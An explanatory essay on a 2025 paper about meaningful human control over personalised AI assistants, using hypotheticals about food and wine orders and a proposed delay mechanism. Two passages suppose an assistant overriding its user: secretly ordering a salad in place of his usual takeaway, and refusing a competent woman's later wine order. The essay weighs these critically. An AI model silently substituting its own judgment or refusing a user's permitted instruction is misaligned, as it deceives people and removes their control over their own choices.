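*Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between serving people's exact preferences and serving an idealised version of them. An assistant that follows exact preferences may not detect that those preferences are changing, or may keep someone in a bad routine. One that follows idealised preferences may do things its user finds hard to understand.

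Suppose an assistant has ordered a man the same takeaway every Thursday for a year, and he is now trying to eat better. If it keeps placing the order, it serves a habit he wants to break. If it orders him a salad without telling him, it may have identified the right desire, but he has lost the chance to decide for himself.

Kuilman and colleagues examine whether people could keep "meaningful human control" over such assistants. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons and has two main conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, and its actions must be traceable to someone who understands it and can take responsibility. In practice, an assistant would need explicit limits on what it may do, and its user would need to understand it well enough to step in.

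They doubt that designers can easily turn these conditions into rules, because assistants do many kinds of tasks for very different people. A rule that suits booking travel may not suit writing to a grieving friend. They also expect assistants to benefit some people more than others. Their argument is about how designers should build assistants, and they don't measure how existing ones behave.

Instructions can express unwanted desires too. On Sunday, a woman might tell her assistant not to let her buy wine during the week, and on Wednesday tell it to order a bottle. If it obeys the second instruction, it may help her do what she was trying to avoid. If it refuses, it overrules a competent adult who may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as a friend coming to dinner.

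One possible compromise is a delay like those in Phone Dashboard. The assistant could remind her of what she said on Sunday and place the order 20 minutes later unless she cancelled it. She would still make the final decision, but the craving would have some time to pass. Researchers could assign different delays at random and ask people the next morning whether they were glad of the result. They would also have to ask why people cancelled, since some might have walked to the shop instead.
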